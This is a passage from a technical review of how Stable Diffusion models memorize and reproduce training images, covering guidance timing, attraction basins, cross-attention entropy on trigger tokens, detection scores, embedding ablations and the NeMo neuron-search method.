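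$$P_b(\lambda) = \frac{q_b\,e^{\lambda}}{q_b\,e^{\lambda} + 1 - q_b} \quad (b = p \text{ or } \emptyset), \qquad G(\lambda) = P_p(\lambda) - P_\emptyset(\lambda)$$

The table works this out for a strongly memorized prompt, with $q_p = 0.9$ and $q_\emptyset = 0.001$.

| Evidence $\lambda$ | Probability of $x^*$ with the prompt | Probability without it | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0.0004 | below 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
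| −2.2 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| 2.35 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.979 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.129 | 0.870 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.477 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.043 |

The gap is 0.90 at the start, peaks near 0.98 and then closes as the promptless probability rises to match the prompted one. It is also nearly zero at the other end of the table, where the latent is so unlike $x^*$ that $x^*$ is implausible even with the memorized prompt. A small difference between the predictions can therefore mean either that there is no copying or that it is almost finished.

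At $\lambda = 10$, the promptless prediction still gives 4.3% of its weight to other images, and guidance multiplies that share by 6.5, which can spoil the copy. By $\lambda = 15$, the share has fallen to about 0.03%, too little to do so.

This affects how to interpret the magnitude metric of Wen and colleagues, because the difference between clean predictions is a rescaled version of the text-conditional noise prediction:

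$$\Delta_t = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big)$$

At any fixed step, both quantities rank prompts in the same order. Across steps, however, the factor in front falls from about 10 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$ to about 0.1 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$, so the two clean predictions can converge on the same image while the noise predictions stay as far apart as before.

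The model describes probabilities, whereas $\Delta_t$ is a distance between latents. Kim and colleagues show that the length of $\Delta_t$ stays close to $G(\lambda)$ times the length of $x^*$ if the other candidates contribute little to either prediction. When they contribute a lot, the curve is only a rough approximation.

### Measurements on 446 prompts

Kim and colleagues tested the account on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using the 446 of Webster's 500 prompts whose training images they could obtain. They generated 20 images per prompt with 50 steps and a guidance strength of 7.5. They classed a prompt as memorized if any of its 20 images scored above 0.7 on SSCD against the prompt's training image. By this test, 135 prompts were memorized, and they called the other 311 normal.

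At the first step, the clean prediction with the prompt lay closer to $x^*$ for memorized prompts than for normal ones, and the guided prediction lay closer to $m + s(x^* - m)$. Over the next few steps, the median distance between the prediction with the prompt and $x^*$ fell sharply for memorized prompts and rose for normal ones. The difference between the two clean predictions rose to a single early peak in both groups, then declined gradually, and it was larger for memorized prompts during most of the run. Kim and colleagues found similar results on Stable Diffusion v2.1, on the Realistic Vision model, and on v1.4 with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step.

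The best evidence for this account is that the prediction changes with the prompt. The result could easily have been different. For example, the predictions for memorized prompts might have settled on $x^*$ only halfway through the run.

Other measurements are less informative. To estimate $m$, Kim and colleagues averaged 4,096 of the model's own promptless predictions from pure noise. A new promptless prediction close to that average shows that these predictions hardly depend on the noise, but not that they match the true average of the training latents. The team also checked that the measured change in the promptless prediction equals the integral above, but this is a mathematical identity, so the match mainly confirms that they computed it correctly. Larger changes tended to accompany higher SSCD scores in the finished images, which is more interesting. The early peak also appears with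 normal prompts, so the peak alone isn't a sign of copying.

The normal group also includes prompts that copy training images. At least 210 of its 311 prompts carry one of Webster's copy labels, which also cover template and retrieval memorization. A comparison with prompts that copy nothing might show larger differences.

### Attraction basins and the timing of guidance

If the early guided steps move the latent toward $x^*$, leaving guidance out of those steps should prevent the copy. Jain and colleagues had already tested this. They started each run with $s = 0$, so the sampler used only the prediction made without the prompt, and switched to normal guidance at a chosen time. Their time index counts down from 1,000 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, in jumps of 20.

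For the memorized prompt "Here's What You Need to Know About St. Vincent's Apple Music Radio Show", switching guidance on at $t = 779$ or earlier produced the memorized image, but switching it on one step later, at $t = 759$, produced a different one. This cutoff varied with the starting noise.

Jain and colleagues describe this using terms from dynamical systems. They call a training image an *attractor* for a prompt if guided runs end very near it regardless of the starting noise. The *attraction basin* is the set of latent and time pairs from which a guided run will almost certainly end there. They picture it as a funnel that narrows as the noise falls. A run without guidance starts inside the basin and drifts out at what they call the *transition point*.

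Finding the transition point directly would require finishing a guided image from every step. Jain and colleagues instead use a measure that takes less computation, the size of the text-conditional noise prediction during the unguided run. For memorized prompts it starts high and drops steeply just before the run leaves the basin, while for ordinary prompts it stays low and nearly flat. They keep guidance off until it reaches its first local minimum, then switch guidance on for the rest of the run. In the original v1.4, the exit time varied with the prompt and the starting noise, and two of their examples left the basin at about $t = 800$ and $t = 650$. After they fine-tuned v2.1 on 10,000 LAION images, the exit generally came at about $t = 500$, so they could use one fixed switching time.

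A late exit leaves few steps in which the prompt can shape the image. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried *opposite guidance*, which makes $s$ negative before the transition point to push the latent away from the prompt. This made the exit happen earlier. The table shows their results, using SSCD to measure similarity to the training images.

| Model | Guidance | Mean similarity | 95th percentile of similarity | CLIP score |
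| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v2.1 fine-tuned on 10,000 images | throughout | – | 0.650 | 0.303 |
| | delayed | – | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| | opposite, then normal | – | 0.381 | 0.302 |
| v1.4 fine-tuned on 200 heavily repeated images and 120,000 others | throughout | 0.551 | 0.798 | 0.311 |
| | delayed | 0.287 | 0.589 | 0.302 |
| | opposite, then normal | 0.284 | 0.692 | 0.291 |
| Original v1.4, 500 memorized prompts | throughout | 0.551 | 0.926 | 0.314 |
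| | delayed | 0.300 | 0.872 | 0.290 |
| | opposite, then normal | 0.261 | 0.868 | 0.287 |

Delaying guidance reduced similarity in all three models. In the fine-tuned v2.1, similarity more than halved while outputs matched their prompts almost as well as before, so a weaker prompt does not seem to explain the drop. The sharp change in the St. Vincent example is also evidence against that explanation, because guidance acts on roughly 40 steps in either case, and losing one should not weaken the prompt much.

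For the original v1.4, the CLIP score fell further, and the 95th percentile hardly moved. With delayed guidance, at least one output in twenty still scored 0.872 or higher, well above the usual threshold for a copy. The rule based on the first local minimum evidently fails for some prompts or seeds, even though the mean improved.

In both fine-tuned models, opposite guidance left the most similar outputs closer to the training images than delay alone did, so it is not just a stronger version of delay.

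Delaying guidance also reduced similarity to the training images in a setting where exact copying was not always present. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned v2.1 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and withheld guidance until $t = 600$. The 95th percentile of similarity fell from 0.370 to 0.276. Both values are low, so the result concerns general resemblance to the training set more than copying. Jain and colleagues also cite work on ordinary generation that found strong guidance in the early steps harmful, so part of the benefit of delay may have nothing to do with memorization.

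### Choosing the starting noise

The exit time depends on the starting noise, which is surprising for prompts that give the same picture from nearly every seed. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Adjusting Initial Noise to Mitigate Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They suspected that some starting points are closer to the edge of the basin, and that a smaller text-conditional noise prediction at the first step would identify them.

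To test the idea, they altered the starting noise to shrink that first prediction, then ran the sampler without guidance. The steep drop came earlier with stronger alterations, and in one run with the strongest alteration it effectively disappeared.

This allowed guidance to begin sooner. Han and colleagues switched it on between $t = 780$ and $t = 720$ with unaltered noise, and between $t = 900$ and $t = 840$ with altered noise. The altered noise still gave lower SSCD scores at similar CLIP scores. A second method used gradient descent on each starting latent until the first-step value fell below a target, then applied guidance from the first step. On 500 prompts for v1.4 and 219 for v2.0, this method gave the best balance of low similarity and fidelity to the prompt among the methods they compared.

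Han and colleagues' optimization of the starting noise is better evidence about the mechanism than Wen and colleagues' embedding adjustment, because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But gradient descent may make the noise unlike the Gaussian noise the network was trained on, which could itself weaken the network's response to the prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2025) also optimizes the starting noise, but with a measure of curvature.

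The result conflicts with the strict definition of an attractor, under which every starting latent leads to the copy. Some latents evidently do not, though ordinary sampling probably seldom finds them. The result also exposes a limitation of the derivation by Kim and colleagues, in which all starting points become equivalent as $\bar\alpha_T$ goes to zero because the starting noise stops carrying information about the image. Han and colleagues exploit the variation among starting points that disappears in this limit.

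### Where the two accounts meet

Kim et al. and Jain et al. agree that the early guided steps largely decide whether a copy appears. For the later steps, Jain et al.'s plots show that the text-conditional noise prediction stays large to the end when guidance is on from the start, whereas Kim et al.'s show the difference between clean predictions shrinking. Despite the apparent disagreement, both observations can be correct, because the factor that links the two quantities falls steeply during the run.

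The probability model also suggests why the exit from a basin is so abrupt, although Kim and colleagues do not use it for this. Without guidance, nothing pulls the latent toward $x^*$, so it begins to resemble some other image and the evidence for $x^*$ drops below zero. In the worked example, the probability of $x^*$ with the prompt falls from 0.9 to 0.5 by $\lambda = -2.2$ and to almost nothing by $\lambda = -10$. The prompt then no longer makes $x^*$ probable, and the difference between the predictions collapses. A guided run moves the other way, toward high evidence. On this reading, the transition point comes when the latent has become too unlike $x^*$ for the prompt to make $x^*$ probable again.

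Neither account predicts when that will happen for a given prompt and seed. Jain and colleagues define the basin by its outcome, so saying that a latent lies in the basin does not explain why it leads to a copy. They found, however, that the exit is sudden and that an easily measured drop tends to mark it. Kim and colleagues attribute the pull to a low loss on one image and caption, but they do not explain why the loss is low for that pair or identify the weights responsible.

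It is also unclear how much of the copying depends on guidance. In the idealized model, the term $(s-1)\Delta_1$ in the final error vanishes at $s = 1$, so a memorized prompt can produce its copy without any exaggeration if the prediction with the prompt is accurate. A real network's predictions are only approximately right, and guidance may turn a rough resemblance into a copy. Kim and colleagues use a strength of 7.5 in all their measurements, and the timing experiments compare full guidance with none or with its opposite. A useful missing comparison would count how many of the same prompts still produce copies at $s = 1$.

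Neither account covers models without prompts, which can also copy training images. Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, trained such a model on 4,096 small greyscale photographs of faces. They define a basin more strictly, as a region from which the model will produce the copy however each remaining step is nudged, as long as every nudge stays below a fixed size.

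They tested this on 5,000 runs that ended in copies, using an optimizer to search for nudges that would lead to a different image. They aligned the runs by a marker based on changes in curvature. At one of the nudge sizes they tried, the optimizer prevented the copy in 96% of runs ten steps before the marker, 54% at the marker, and 7% ten steps after it. Random nudges of the same size almost never worked. The figures show that escape became harder, but they don't locate the exact edge of a basin, because the optimizer could fail to find an escape that exists.

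A run can therefore commit to a training image with no prompt and no guidance, but the order of events is different. With a memorized prompt, nearly every run starts inside the basin, and Jain and colleagues had to withhold guidance for the run to leave it. In the model of faces, small nudges can still change the outcome when a run starts, and the run commits later. The starting noise determines which image it will copy, if any.

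## Cross-attention that stays on trigger tokens

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt affects the noise prediction only through the cross-attention layers, so the unusually large response to a memorized prompt must come through those layers. Ren and colleagues examined how the model distributes attention over a memorized prompt's tokens.

Stable Diffusion v1.4 pads every short prompt to 77 tokens. These are the beginning token, the prompt tokens (the user's words) and the summary tokens (the end token and the padding).

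Ren and colleagues compared Webster's memorized prompts with 500 ordinary prompts written by ChatGPT. With ordinary prompts, the beginning token, which carries no information about the prompt, received over 80% of the attention at every denoising step, and its share grew as the image took shape. The attention weights at each image location must sum to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when that location uses nothing from the text. Ren and colleagues suggest that the late steps mostly remove noise and depend little on the prompt.

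With memorized prompts, more of the attention stayed on particular prompt and summary tokens throughout the run. Ren and colleagues call these trigger tokens, but they identify them by the attention the tokens receive. An experiment is needed to determine whether the copying depends on these tokens.

Accounts differ on how much attention the beginning token loses in memorized generation. Ren and colleagues, based on example maps, describe it as receiving very little. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) reports that it consistently receives the majority for both memorized and ordinary prompts. A moderate drop in its share would be enough to produce the differences described below.

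### Why concentrated attention can have high entropy

To measure how widely attention is spread, Ren and colleagues use its entropy:

$$E_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i \log \bar a_i$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the attention on token $i$ at step $t$, averaged over all layers, heads and image locations, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The entropy is 0 if one token receives all the attention and $\log N$ if every token receives the same amount.

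Late in the run, memorized prompts have higher attention entropy than ordinary ones, even though attention that concentrates on a few trigger tokens would seem to have low entropy. An example with five tokens and invented numbers shows why.

| | Beginning | "mountain" | "goat" | End | Padding | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, first step | 0.82 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.72 |
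| Ordinary, last step | 0.94 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.31 |
| Memorized, first and last step | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary prompt, attention shifts to the beginning token and the entropy falls by more than half. For the memorized prompt, attention on "goat" stays at 22%, so the entropy does not change. It starts slightly below the ordinary prompt's entropy and ends far above it. If we drop the beginning token and rescale the other four to sum to 1, the entropy at both steps is 1.39 for the ordinary prompt and 0.50 for the memorized one. The memorized prompt's attention is therefore more concentrated among the tokens that carry information, although at the end of the run it is more spread out over all the tokens.

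Ren and colleagues measured the same crossing on v1.4. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) summarizes the finding as lower entropy for memorized prompts, but their entropy is lower only early in the run.

High entropy alone does not reveal a trigger token. In the example, the ordinary prompt has the highest entropy at the first step, when no token stands out except the beginning token. Averaging over image locations before computing the entropy also loses information about individual locations. If half the locations attend only to "mountain" and the other half only to "goat", each location has an entropy of 0, but the average distribution has an entropy of 0.69.

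### Kinds of copy and layers of the network

In Webster's set, the summary tokens together received more attention than the prompt tokens for matching copies, but less for the other two kinds, retrieved copies and templates. Ren and colleagues attribute this to how much the captions vary. Matching copies have captions that differ completely from one another, and the summary tokens can identify a caption as a whole. Retrieved copies and templates come from groups of prompts with the same sentence pattern, so a few shared words may be enough.

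In all three kinds, attention on the summary tokens fell more slowly during the run than with ordinary prompts. Ren and colleagues conjecture that in an ordinary image of two dogs on grass, some locations use "dogs" and others use "grass", whereas in a memorized image every location can use the same trigger tokens.

Zhao and colleagues looked at the end token separately. In their verbatim example on v1.4, the end token received much more attention than in an ordinary prompt at every step, though several other tokens often had even higher peaks. In typical template copies on v2.0, it received less attention than in ordinary prompts early on, and the two levels converged later. This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' result, because a share that starts lower and ends at the same level has fallen more slowly.

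Some layers separate memorized from ordinary prompts much earlier than the average over all layers does. Ren and colleagues found that the separation at the first step was clearest in the fourth and fifteenth of the 16 cross-attention layers of v1.4, and in the third and fourth layers of v2.0.

Zhao and colleagues tracked attention on the end token through v1.4 for three prompts: a memorized one, a paraphrase of it that produced much less copying, and an unrelated one. With the memorized prompt, attention was highest in the middle block, followed by the blocks leading down to it, and it stayed high. With the other two prompts, it soon decayed. Because the paraphrase has nearly the same meaning as the memorized prompt, this suggests that the persistent attention depends on the memorized wording, though one set of prompts is limited evidence.

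### Two detection scores

Ren and colleagues built two detectors from these observations. The first uses the last fifth of the sampling steps, so in a run of 50 steps it averages over ten:

$$D = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=0}^{9}\Big(E_t + \big|S_t - S_T\big|\Big)$$

$S_t$ is the part of the entropy sum that comes from the summary tokens. The second term in the brackets measures how much $S_t$ has changed since the first step, and adding it is hard to reconcile with the explanation. If the summary tokens lose attention more slowly in memorized generation, the second term should be smaller for memorized prompts, while the first term is larger, so subtracting the second term would make more sense.

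The second detector is the entropy in one layer at the first step, written $E^{l}_{t=T}$. Ren and colleagues use layer $l = 4$ for both models. The table compares the two scores with Ren and colleagues' own runs of the magnitude metric from Wen and colleagues, using one image per prompt. The true positive rates are at a 3% false positive rate, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures at 1%.

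| Score | Steps run | v1.4: AUC | v1.4: TPR at 3% FPR | v1.4: seconds | v2.0: AUC | v2.0: TPR at 3% FPR | v2.0: seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude metric | 1 | 0.9662 | 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.9215 | 0.580 | 0.315 |
| Magnitude metric | 50 | 0.9957 | 0.988 | 2.582 | 0.9831 | 0.963 | 6.072 |
| $D$ | 50 | 0.9998 | 0.997 | 1.745 | 0.9783 | 0.881 | 4.220 |
| $E^{4}_{t=T}$ | 1 | 0.9933 | 0.980 | 0.116 | 0.9968 | 0.977 | 0.281 |

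The first-step entropy did very well on both models for so little computation. $D$ was almost perfect on v1.4 but weaker than the 50-step magnitude metric on v2.0, and it can flag a prompt only when the image is nearly finished. The entropy scores do not need a prediction with an empty prompt, but this saves time only if the image will not be generated with guidance, which requires that prediction anyway.

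*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) later reported much lower figures for the entropy method. Its comparison used 500 ordinary prompts from COCO, Lexica and GPT-4, and the method's AUC was 0.957 on v1.4 and 0.848 on v2.0, with TPRs at 1% FPR of 0.427 and 0.105. The stricter false positive rate explains part of the fall in TPR, but not the fall in AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

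The choice of ordinary prompts may be one reason. ChatGPT writes tidy descriptions, while many of the memorized prompts are headlines and product listings from the web. A detector tested on those two groups could score well partly by detecting the difference in style. Lian and colleagues describe the method they ran only as the entropy of the cross-attention distributions. That description fits either score, so the two sets of results may not correspond exactly.

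### Removing or weakening attention

To test whether copying needs the high-attention tokens, Ren and colleagues regenerated each image with the same prompt and seed while masking more and more tokens. They started with the tokens that received the least attention and never masked the beginning token. Masking sets a token's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight becomes zero and the remaining tokens share its attention.

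Ordinary images changed quickly as tokens were removed. Memorized images hardly changed even with 60% of the tokens gone, but past 90% they changed faster than the ordinary ones. So a minority of tokens is enough to produce the copy. Kim and No count an average of about 20 tokens in Webster's labelled prompts for v1.4, so a 60% cut from a typical prompt must remove at least 26 summary tokens. The model can evidently produce the copy without many of the summary tokens, as long as the ones with the most attention remain.

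The stability may have another explanation. A memorized prompt produces the same image from almost any starting noise, so its output may also withstand many other changes. Removing the same number of tokens in the opposite order, starting with those that receive the most attention, would help separate the two explanations.

Ren and colleagues' method for preventing copies comes closer to that test. It masks all the summary tokens and multiplies the beginning token's score by a factor $C$ before the softmax. With $C$ between 1.1 and 1.25, average similarity to the training images fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3. Either change alone left some copies. Setting $C = 2$ without the mask also prevented copying, but a celebrity named in the prompt could become unrecognizable in the images.

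That loss is a sign that the scaling weakens the whole prompt. When the beginning token's score rises, the softmax shrinks every other token's weight by the same factor. The tokens with the most attention lose the most, as Ren and colleagues point out, but only in absolute terms. In the invented example, raising the beginning token from 0.75 to 0.90 cuts "goat" from 0.22 to 0.088 and "mountain" from 0.01 to 0.004, so "goat" still has 22 times as much attention as "mountain". Like the embedding adjustment of Wen and colleagues, the scaling would therefore probably prevent a prompt-dependent copy whatever the mechanism.

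Zhao and colleagues tried a narrower change. They found the highest attention each token received at any image location, then scaled down the scores of only those tokens whose highest value was more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean. They tested this on prompts whose outputs scored above 0.7 on SSCD: 72 verbatim and 143 template prompts for v1.4, and 96 template prompts for v2.0. The table gives the average SSCD for each method's best setting among those that kept the CLIP score above a fixed minimum.

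| Prompts | No change | Embedding adjustment (Wen and colleagues) | Ren and colleagues | Flagged tokens only (Zhao and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1.4, verbatim | 0.875 | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| v1.4, template | 0.776 | 0.545 | 0.602 | 0.530 |
| v2.0, template | 0.735 | 0.260 | 0.356 | 0.193 |

For verbatim copies, all three methods reach the same result, so comparing them reveals little about which tokens matter. Zhao and colleagues also searched thresholds of 0.01 to 0.05 standard deviations in that case, which would flag nearly every token above the average. The template results are more informative. Ren and colleagues' method, which masks summary tokens, does worst of the three, consistent with their finding that templates rely less on those tokens.

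Ren and colleagues also skipped fine-tuning examples whose attention entropy exceeded a threshold set separately for each noise level. This reduced similarity to about 0.2 with little effect on the CLIP score. Like the similar experiment by Wen and colleagues, it is weak evidence about cause.

### Which embeddings the copy needs

Kim and No changed the text embeddings instead of the attention weights. They used v1.4 and 458 prompts that each consistently reproduce a single training image, and measured SSCD between each altered output and the output from the unaltered embeddings.

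| Change to the embeddings | Average SSCD |
| --- | --- |
| End token set to zero | 0.95 |
| Padding replaced with the end token's embedding | 0.85 |
| All but the beginning token replaced with the end token's embedding | 0.49 |
| Prompt tokens set to zero | 0.42 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 |
| End token and padding set to zero | 0.04 |

Removing the padding stopped the model from reproducing the training image, but removing the end token made almost no difference. Kim and No attribute this to the v1.4 tokenizer, which pads a short prompt by repeating the end token and so gives the U-Net dozens of near-identical embeddings. CLIP's training explicitly optimizes only the end token's embedding to represent the sentence, so the padding repeats CLIP's best summary of the caption.

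Removing the prompt tokens' own embeddings damaged the copy less than removing the padding did, so much of a trigger word's effect seems to reach the U-Net through the summary tokens.

Kim and No's average of 0.42 does not support their further conclusion that the prompt embeddings have minimal influence. It is far below the usual threshold of 0.7 and also below the 0.5 they use, so removing the prompt tokens spoils many copies too. The result may also not hold for templates, because their prompts are of the kind for which Ren and colleagues found the most attention on summary tokens.

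A token whose embedding is set to zero still takes part in the softmax, unlike a masked token. Its key and value are both zero, so it has a score of 0 and can still receive attention, but it adds nothing to the output. With more than 50 padding tokens set to zero, much of the attention could go to them, which would weaken the prompt tokens as well.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by padding prompts with exclamation marks instead of end tokens. The exclamation marks come after the prompt, so their embeddings can still carry information about it. The average SSCD fell to 0.14, while the CLIP score on 1,500 ordinary prompts stayed at 0.35. Copying therefore depends on the particular padding embeddings that the U-Net saw in training, in a way that ordinary generation does not. I don't think a general weakening of the prompt explains this, because ordinary images would then have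 matched their prompts less well.

### Other text encoders and joint attention

Stable Diffusion 2 uses a different text encoder, OpenCLIP, which already pads with exclamation marks. Kim and No argue that this padding, more than the removal of duplicates from the training data, explains why v2.1 makes so few exact copies. The exclamation-mark test on v1.4 makes the idea plausible, but version 2 introduced both changes at once. Separating their effects would require training a model with only one of the changes.

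The attention pattern does not depend on repeated end tokens. On v2.0, whose memorized prompts are nearly all templates, Ren and colleagues again found that attention to the summary tokens fell more slowly for memorized prompts and that entropy was higher. In this version, the entropy was higher even in the early steps.

Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a transformer and uses joint attention, in which image and text features attend to one another in the same layers. Zhao and colleagues consider Ren and colleagues' method inapplicable to this model. They ran Webster's 500 prompts on it, and only 39 gave outputs with an SSCD score above 0.3. Scaling down the flagged tokens reduced the average score on those 39 prompts from 0.337 to 0.204.

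Lian and colleagues kept 32 prompts by the same rule and changed only the part of joint attention that carries text information into image features. Their method, which targets selected attention heads, lowered the average from 0.337 to 0.222. Inserting random tokens into the prompt lowered it to 0.225, but the images then matched their prompts less well.

Scores this low do not indicate copies, so neither test shows how joint attention behaves during copying. Webster also collected the prompts from older models. Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorized other images, and finding them would take a new search.

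### Whether attention causes the copying

Lian and colleagues split the prompt's effect on a head's output $H = AV$ into a part from the attention weights $A$ and a part from the value vectors $V$, with $c$ for the run with the prompt and $u$ for the one with an empty prompt:

$$H^c - H^u = (A^c - A^u)\,V^u + A^c\,(V^c - V^u)$$

The first term is the effect of attention moving between tokens, and the second is the effect of the tokens having different content. The beginning token has the same embedding in both runs, so it contributes nothing to the second term. Attention on it brings in no content from the prompt, while attention on a trigger token brings in that token's value vector. Attention thus controls how much of the prompt's content enters, but two prompts with identical attention weights can still produce different images.

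The timing suggests that part of the unusual attention is a result of copying. The timing experiments with guidance indicate that the early steps largely determine whether a copy appears, but entropy averaged over the network separates the two groups better at the last step than at the first. By the end, the latent already shows the memorized picture, and the queries computed from it may match the trigger tokens for that reason. This cannot explain the separation in layer 4 at the first step, when the latent is pure noise.

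Attention in the later steps may still contribute to memorization. Zhao and colleagues balanced low similarity and fidelity to the prompt better when they scaled down the flagged tokens at every step than when they did so only in the first half of the run.

They also ran memorized prompts with a guidance strength of 1, so that guidance didn't amplify the prompt's effect. With no other change, the average SSCD was still 0.571, compared with about 0.07 for ordinary prompts on v1.4. Much of the resemblance therefore comes from the model's ordinary prediction with the prompt.

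The interventions show that copying depends on certain text content passing through cross-attention. They leave open whether the unusual attention weights turn this content into a copy, because masking a token or lowering its score also reduces how much of its value vector gets through, and replacing an embedding changes both its key and its value. A more direct test would combine the attention weights from a memorized prompt with the value vectors from a paraphrase, and then do the reverse. If the model copied the image only when given the memorized prompt's value vectors, attention would mainly be a route for the content that triggers copying.

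## Neurons, weights and attention heads whose removal stops the copying

Researchers have also tested what copying depends on by leaving the prompt unchanged and switching off parts of the network. They have tried this with single neurons in the cross-attention layers, individual weights in the feed-forward layers that follow them, and whole attention heads. In each case, removing a fairly small number of the right parts stopped most of the copying in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

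### How NeMo searches for neurons

NeMo, an algorithm by Hintersdorf and colleagues, takes one memorized prompt and returns a list of neurons. A neuron here is one output of the value matrix $W_V$ in a cross-attention layer, and it supplies one number in each token's value vector. Switching the neuron off sets that number to zero for every token.

NeMo searches seven of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion v1.4: the six in the down blocks, where the U-Net reduces the resolution, and the one in the middle block. These seven layers have 5,760 value neurons in total. To decide where to search, Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off layers one at a time for 100 memorized prompts. Among the value layers, the first and seventh affected copying most, and the nine in the up blocks hardly affected it. Switching off some of the layers that compute attention keys also made the images less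 similar to the training images, but the new images often failed to match the prompt or looked worse.

Value neurons are also easier to study one at a time. A key neuron acts through the softmax, so its effect depends on all the other key neurons in the layer, whereas a value neuron's activation feeds into the layer's output without that interaction.

The search has to check many times whether the copying has stopped, so it needs a fast test. NeMo runs only the first denoising step, without guidance, from ten random seeds. For each seed it takes the difference between the noise prediction and the starting noise, $\delta = \epsilon_\theta(x_T, e_p) - x_T$, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. With a memorized prompt, $\delta$ already has the rough structure of the final image, so it looks similar from every seed. NeMo measures the similarity between seeds $i$ and $j$ with a standard index called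 SSIM:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_i\mu_j + C_1}{\mu_i^2+\mu_j^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ij} + C_2}{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each difference, $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between differences $i$ and $j$, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical images score 1.

A prompt's score is the highest SSIM among all pairs of seeds. Hintersdorf and colleagues computed it for 50,000 ordinary LAION prompts and set the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation, or 0.428. They treat the copying as stopped when a prompt's score falls below this threshold. The score also detects memorization fairly well, with an AUC of 0.98 and a true positive rate of 87.6% at a 1% false positive rate.

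The pseudocode in the paper's appendix describes a slightly different test, which compares each $\delta$ made with some neurons off against those made with every neuron on. The two tests could give different results if switching neurons off made every seed converge on some new picture. The $\delta$s from different seeds would then still be similar to one another, but no longer to those made with every neuron on.

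The search then runs as follows.

1. For each neuron $i$ in layer $l$, compute its activation $a_i^l$ on the prompt, averaged in absolute value over the tokens. Compare it with the mean $\mu_i^l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i^l$ of the same neuron on ordinary prompts: $z_i^l = (a_i^l - \mu_i^l)/\sigma_i^l$.
2. Switch off every neuron whose $z$ is larger than 5 in absolute value. If the score is still too high, lower this limit by 0.25 and also switch off the most active neuron in each layer, then the two most active, and so on until the score drops below 0.428.
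3. Switch one layer's candidates back on while the rest stay off. If the score stays below the threshold, drop that layer's candidates from the list. Repeat for each layer.
4. Do the same for each remaining neuron.

Step 2 adds the most active neurons to the list because some neurons vary so much on ordinary prompts that no activation gives them a large $z$. The last two steps shorten the list considerably. Without them, its median length is 26.5 neurons for verbatim prompts and 674.5 for template prompts.

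NeMo's final list is a small set of neurons that is enough to stop the copying when switched off, but it can omit other neurons involved. Suppose a copy needs two neurons, A and B, so that switching off either one prevents it. NeMo switches A back on while B is still off. The copy does not return, so NeMo removes A from the list. It then switches B back on, the copy returns, and B stays on the list. The final list contains only B, although the copy needed both neurons, and testing B first would have left only A.

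### What happens without these neurons

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested NeMo on the 500 Webster prompts that Wen and colleagues selected. They classed a prompt as verbatim if at least one of ten images scored above 0.7 on SSCD against the training image, and as template otherwise. NeMo returned a median of 4 neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. The table gives the median SSCD scores, with the same number of random neurons from the same layers as a control.

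| Prompts | Neurons off | Similarity to training image | Similarity to the output with all neurons on | Similarity between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim | none | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Verbatim | random | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Verbatim | NeMo's | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Template | none | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Template | random | 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.16 |
| Template | NeMo's | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

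For verbatim prompts, changing these few neurons lowered similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, and different seeds produced different pictures again. The CLIP score fell only from 0.32 to 0.31. In the same comparison, Wen and colleagues' embedding adjustment lowered similarity to 0.04 and Ren and colleagues' attention scaling lowered it to 0.08, so the surprising part of the result is how few neurons had to change.

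Weakening the neurons instead of switching them off gave intermediate results. Similarity on verbatim prompts was 0.79 with activations scaled to 75% of normal, 0.62 at 50% and 0.20 at 25%. Reversing the sign of the activations reduced copying no further than setting them to zero did.

The results for template prompts are much harder to interpret. Even with every neuron on, the images from these prompts barely resembled the training image or one another by SSCD, so there was almost no measured copying to stop. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that SSCD is a poor measure of copying for these prompts, because the images reproduce only parts of a training image. They rely instead on similarity to the unaltered output, which fell from 1.00 to 0.05 when the selected neurons were turned off. This drop shows that those neurons strongly affect the picture, but a picture can change a great deal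 and still contain a copied part.

NeMo identified a single neuron for 28 of the verbatim prompts, and five or fewer for two-thirds of them. It also identified five or fewer for about 30% of template prompts, but 50 or more for roughly a third. For a few prompts, mostly templates, it identified over 100 neurons, and the copying continued even when all of them were turned off. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that template prompts involve more neurons because their images vary more.

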